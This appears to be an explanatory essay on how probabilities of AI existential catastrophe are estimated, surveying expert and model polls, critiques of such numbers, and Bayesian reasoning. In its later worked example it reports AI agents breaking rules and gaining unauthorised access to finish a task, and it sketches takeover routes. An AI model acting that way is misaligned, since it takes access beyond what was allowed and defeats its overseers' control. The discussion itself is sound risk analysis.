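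The 2026 panel's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, while in the slow one it is only a capable assistant. Someone who gave the rapid scenario a one in four chance and treated every other future as slow would get an overall risk of 4 per cent by 2100. The panel was much less worried than Hubinger. Even assuming rapid progress, its median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050, about half the chance Hubinger gives of everyone dying within ten years.

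The Delphi results look alarming mainly because the study set such a low bar for a catastrophe. The experts' highest estimate was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and hacking, if nobody introduced new safeguards. With practical safeguards, five of the 24 risks stayed above 10 per cent. The 2026 panel considered an even smaller disaster, a single AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Its median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of such an event by 2050, and a one in four chance that, if it came, it would come by 2031. Together these figures imply a chance of roughly 16 per cent by 2031, which is lower than the 21.5 per cent the Delphi experts gave to one category of risk.

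The Delphi definition was broader in one respect, because it included damage to things like democracy and privacy. This may explain part of the gap. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated to real frequencies, and that a small change in the definitions could have moved a risk across the 10 per cent line.

### Asking the machines

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the general question from the 2023 survey to 241 language models. The median answer was 10.0 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of the human researchers' answers lay between 0 and 70 per cent.

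This agreement adds very little evidence because the models were trained on much of the same text, probably including the published surveys, so their answers are not independent. Eighteen per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Developers also train models in how to answer sensitive questions, which may have made the answers more similar.

The typical estimate rose with the price of the model, from 7.0 per cent for the cheapest models to 13.2 per cent for the most expensive. More expensive models are usually more capable, so they may assess the danger better, but they may also just recall the surveys better. Kauk suggests training a model without the published estimates to see whether it gives the same answer. Until somebody does that, the result is evidence about what models have learned from people.

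### Why critics distrust all of these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest criticism in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they republished with a new preface in 2026. They say that if they announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would care about the number until they explained where it came from. They think only past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement can justify a probability to a sceptic.

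An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Human extinction by AI has no such class. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps us estimate how likely anybody is to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

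A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact because the physics is well understood, even though no such impact has happened in human history. Nobody has a comparable theory of what goals training will produce or how governments will react, so estimates rest on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Bareis and colleagues, worry that putting a number on a guess makes it look objective.

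We can test some people's judgement by checking their earlier predictions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters state exactly what they were predicting and by when, then waited to see who was right. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that this is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everyone will die. Forecasts of rare events are hard to test even when people survive to check them. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of each of a hundred similar disasters at 3 per cent and another puts it at 0.4 per cent. The first would expect about three disasters and the second most likely none, so we could usually tell who was better after a hundred cases, but almost certainly not after one.

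Tetlock is now involved in a project that partly gets round this problem by using AI forecasters to predict a range of losses from AI, from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds up to the death of a tenth of humanity. According to Harford, the AI forecasters put the chance that AI will kill about a billion people at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050. Researchers will be able to check the predictions about smaller losses. If those turn out to be accurate, that will be some reason to trust the predictions about large losses, but not a strong one, because the causes of an AI accident that kills a thousand people may be quite different from the causes of one that kills a billion.

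Researchers' answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked another group of researchers how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the more general question, even though one way of reaching an outcome can't be more likely than the outcome itself. The peer-reviewed version, by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and others, reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

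An even larger difference appeared in the 2024 survey. Researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. The definitions aren't identical, but that seems unlikely to explain a 56-year gap. The public's answers may be even less stable. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* highlights a finding that people's estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when they had to answer in odds than when they answered in percentages. The format may influence people who have no settled view, and "1 per cent" can feel like the smallest sensible answer.

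The last problem is that worried researchers may have been more likely to take part. About nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 didn't reply. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the safety researcher Paul Christiano considers what would happen if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the others. In the 2024 survey, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or disempowerment. If Christiano's factor of three applied to them, the share among everyone invited would be about 26 per cent, which would still leave thousands of researchers who think the danger substantial.

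Nobody knows whether the bias is this large, or even its direction. Grace and colleagues tried to reduce it by saying little about the subject beforehand and paying people to take part. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less, and several of the most worried people work there.

Self-selection is much more obvious in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which surveyed 89 people who came to a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was around 50 per cent, ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023. However, the question asked them to assume that companies would face little outside interference. After about an hour of talk and questions, the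 median was around 70 per cent. Newcomers' estimates changed the most, while none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them. Palisade Research's recent video interviews with people from AI companies have the same problem. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade recruited them through its own contacts and admits they aren't representative.

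The philosopher Carissa Véliz told the Irish Times that predictions are guesses, and she writes that they are "all over the place because we are clueless". That is hard to dispute as a description of the surveys, but it supports optimism no more than pessimism. Someone who has no idea how likely a catastrophe is can't be confident that the chance is below one in a thousand.

### Why people still need an estimate

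A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it. If it spends nothing, it is acting as though the risk were close to zero. Saeri and colleagues note that, under international risk-management standards, organisations should rank dangers by how likely and how harmful they are, because nobody has enough money to deal with all of them.

A rough estimate can still be useful. A commenter on Hanania's article argues that a 2 per cent chance of extinction and a 17 per cent chance would call for very similar policies, because either is far too high. This is right for measures with few drawbacks, such as better monitoring of AI agents, which would be worth having even if the risk were well below 2 per cent. The argument is less convincing for something like a worldwide ban on more capable systems, which could delay medical advances and might be worthwhile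 at 17 per cent but not at 0.1 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to governments using forecasts to justify restrictive policies. They don't object to forecasts as research, or to companies using them privately. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that "forecasters said 10 per cent" doesn't meet that standard. They give the example of a ban on releasing powerful models openly, which would hurt some companies and researchers much more than others.

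That is a good reason for officials to publish their arguments along with their numbers, but a weaker reason to do nothing, because allowing a dangerous technology also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* goes further and recommends dismissing long-range forecasts in which the forecasters have little confidence. But low confidence usually means the true risk could be higher or lower than the estimate, so ignoring the forecast amounts to assuming the low end without evidence.

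Forecasts are also hard to use because some already take policy into account. A forecaster may give a low probability of harm because they expect governments to regulate AI in time. That forecast is not a reason to leave AI unregulated, just as a low rate of deaths from fire is no reason to close the fire brigade.

### How the shape of an argument changes the answer

People often estimate the risk by splitting the argument into steps and multiplying their probabilities, as Carlsmith did to get his 5 per cent. The result depends heavily on the probability given to each step. If there are six steps and each has an 80 per cent chance, the chance that all six happen is 0.8^6, or 26 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is 1.6 per cent. These results differ by a factor of 17, yet most people would struggle to say whether their confidence in a claim about future AI is nearer to 50 or 80 per cent.

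The estimate also depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. Dividing each of the six steps in two shouldn't change the answer, because the argument is the same. But someone who feels about 80 per cent sure of anything that sounds likely will now multiply twelve 80 per cents and get 7 per cent instead of 26. A pessimist can do the same by listing six things that all have to go right for humanity to survive. If each is given an 80 per cent chance, the chance of survival comes out at 26 per cent and the chance of catastrophe at 74.

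Multiplying also gives the wrong answer if the steps tend to happen together. Suppose we think AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of the six steps has a 95 per cent chance, and if it is easy, each has a 5 per cent chance. Each step then has a 50 per cent chance overall, so multiplying gives 1.6 per cent. The right answer is about 37 per cent, because if AI is hard to control, all six steps will probably happen. Carlsmith tried to avoid this mistake by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, but that's hard to do well because it means imagining a world in which several things you doubt have already come true.

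Estimating the risk from a single chain of steps can also make it look too small, because other routes may lead to the same outcome. If there are three independent routes to a catastrophe and each has a 2 per cent chance, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94.1 per cent. The total risk is therefore 5.9 per cent, nearly three times the risk from one route alone.

But people can exaggerate the risk by adding up routes that aren't separate. A sudden takeover, a gradual loss of control and an AI-designed plague might all require AI far more capable than today's. If so, the three would tend to be possible in the same futures, and the chance of at least one happening would be lower than 5.9 per cent. If one never happened without the others, it would be 2 per cent. People also tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes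 the story less likely to come true. A vivid account of an AI system seizing a missile base can therefore raise someone's estimate of the risk, even though the system would have to get many things right for the account to come true.

### A way to weigh an argument

These problems make it unwise to adopt someone else's probability estimate, but readers can still judge how much a particular argument should change their own.

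To judge how likely harm is, a reader first needs a claim that specifies an outcome and a deadline, such as "AI will cause human extinction by 2100." "AI is dangerous" is too vague to assess. Evidence about a lesser harm then needs a further argument connecting that harm to extinction.

The reader can next write out every premise, including any that the speaker left unstated. Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests left about a third of their claims about cause and effect unstated, compared with about a tenth of their factual claims. So the reader should look especially for missing claims that one thing would lead to another.

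A reader can then look for the weakest premise. Halving the probability of any step in the chain halves the final answer, so the step to spend time on is the one where well-informed people's estimates differ most. Hardly anyone now doubts that companies will build more capable AI, so it is more useful to argue about whether they could correct a system that misbehaved.

Finally, a reader can ask how much more likely the evidence would be if one view were true than if the other were. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. For example, a reader might start by thinking that AI causes an existential catastrophe in 50 of 1,000 possible futures, or 5 per cent. They then see something they would expect in 60 per cent of the catastrophic futures but only 20 per cent of the others. That leaves 30 catastrophic futures and 190 safe ones, so the chance of catastrophe rises to 30 in 220, or about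 14 per cent.

If the evidence were instead three times as likely in the safe futures, it would fit 10 catastrophic futures and 570 safe ones, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 1.7 per cent. Evidence that was equally likely in both kinds of future would leave the chance at 5 per cent, however dramatic it was.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 5 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by three gives 3 to 19, or about 14 per cent, and dividing by three gives 1 to 57, or about 1.7 per cent. Two people can agree completely about the evidence and still disagree about the risk because they started from different estimates. After the first piece of evidence, someone who began at 0.4 per cent would be at 1.2 per cent, and someone who began at 25 per cent would be at 50 per cent.

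Readers can easily apply a likelihood ratio to the wrong question. Kestin and Soares calculate a ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the increase in their audience's estimates. This is excellent evidence that the event changed people's minds, but it provides almost no evidence about AI, because a persuasive speaker would probably have changed their minds whether or not he was right. Readers can also easily count evidence twice, for example by treating a hundred articles about one break-in as evidence of a hundred break-ins.

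### Trying it on one argument from each side

The argument that the attack on Hugging Face shows AI is likely to cause an existential catastrophe this century has at least four premises: (1) the agents broke rules and gained access they hadn't been given in order to complete a task; (2) more capable systems will do the same in pursuit of much larger aims; (3) people won't be able to stop or correct them; and (4) the resulting loss of control will be permanent. The first is well established. The third looks weakest, because people did shut these agents out, and nobody has seen what happens with a system that can prevent that.

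If AI is on course for catastrophe, we might put the chance of seeing an attack like this one by 2026 at 60 per cent. If developers will eventually learn to prevent such attacks, we might still put it at 40 per cent, because careless testing and badly designed rewards could produce one in the meantime. The likelihood ratio is then 60/40, or 1.5, so someone who thought catastrophe was 5 per cent likely before the attack should move to about 7 per cent.

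Someone else might give a safe future only a 15 per cent chance of containing such an attack. They would get a ratio of 4 and move to about 17 per cent. This disagreement is more useful than one about whether AI is dangerous, because it depends on how often well-meaning developers produce agents that do this. Researchers can study that by looking at more systems from more companies.

On the other side, Steven Pinker argued in October 2026 that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. He thinks people who fear AI instead treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow until a machine knows everything. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes this argument in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*.

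If this is an argument that AI won't overpower humanity, it also needs four premises: (1) knowledge of the world comes from observation and experiment; (2) AI won't be able to gather it much faster than people do; (3) AI will therefore have only a limited advantage in knowledge; and (4) a system with a limited advantage couldn't take control. The first is very plausible. The second is weaker for software, as is Luuk's objection about slow tests. The fourth is the weakest, and Pinker doesn't defend it in what Alexander quotes. Armies with more weapons or better organisation have often conquered countries whose scientists knew as much as the invaders' scientists did. A system that ran millions of copies of itself might have that kind of advantage without knowing everything.

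Alexander's reply has much the same gap. It doesn't show how much control a more intelligent system could gain, which is where Pinker's argument most needed testing. Alexander says that GPT-6 is obviously more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that AI will at some point overtake people. He adds that Pinker has been doubting further progress since 2019. That record is a fair reason to trust Pinker less about how capable AI will become.

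Some evidence does favour Pinker. When Reilly and colleagues gave the best AI agents of 2026 real decisions from laboratory records, the agents rarely chose the right next experiment. We might put the chance of this result at 80 per cent if AI will never be able to overpower people, and at perhaps 60 per cent if AI will eventually become dangerous but isn't yet. Dividing 60 by 80 gives a ratio of 0.75, which would lower someone's estimate that AI will become dangerous from 5 per cent to just under 4.

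These percentages are illustrations, and readers should replace them with their own. But both observations move the estimate by only a point or two, because each side could have expected either of them. Someone who took both into account, and had no reason to think they were connected, would estimate about 5.6 per cent.
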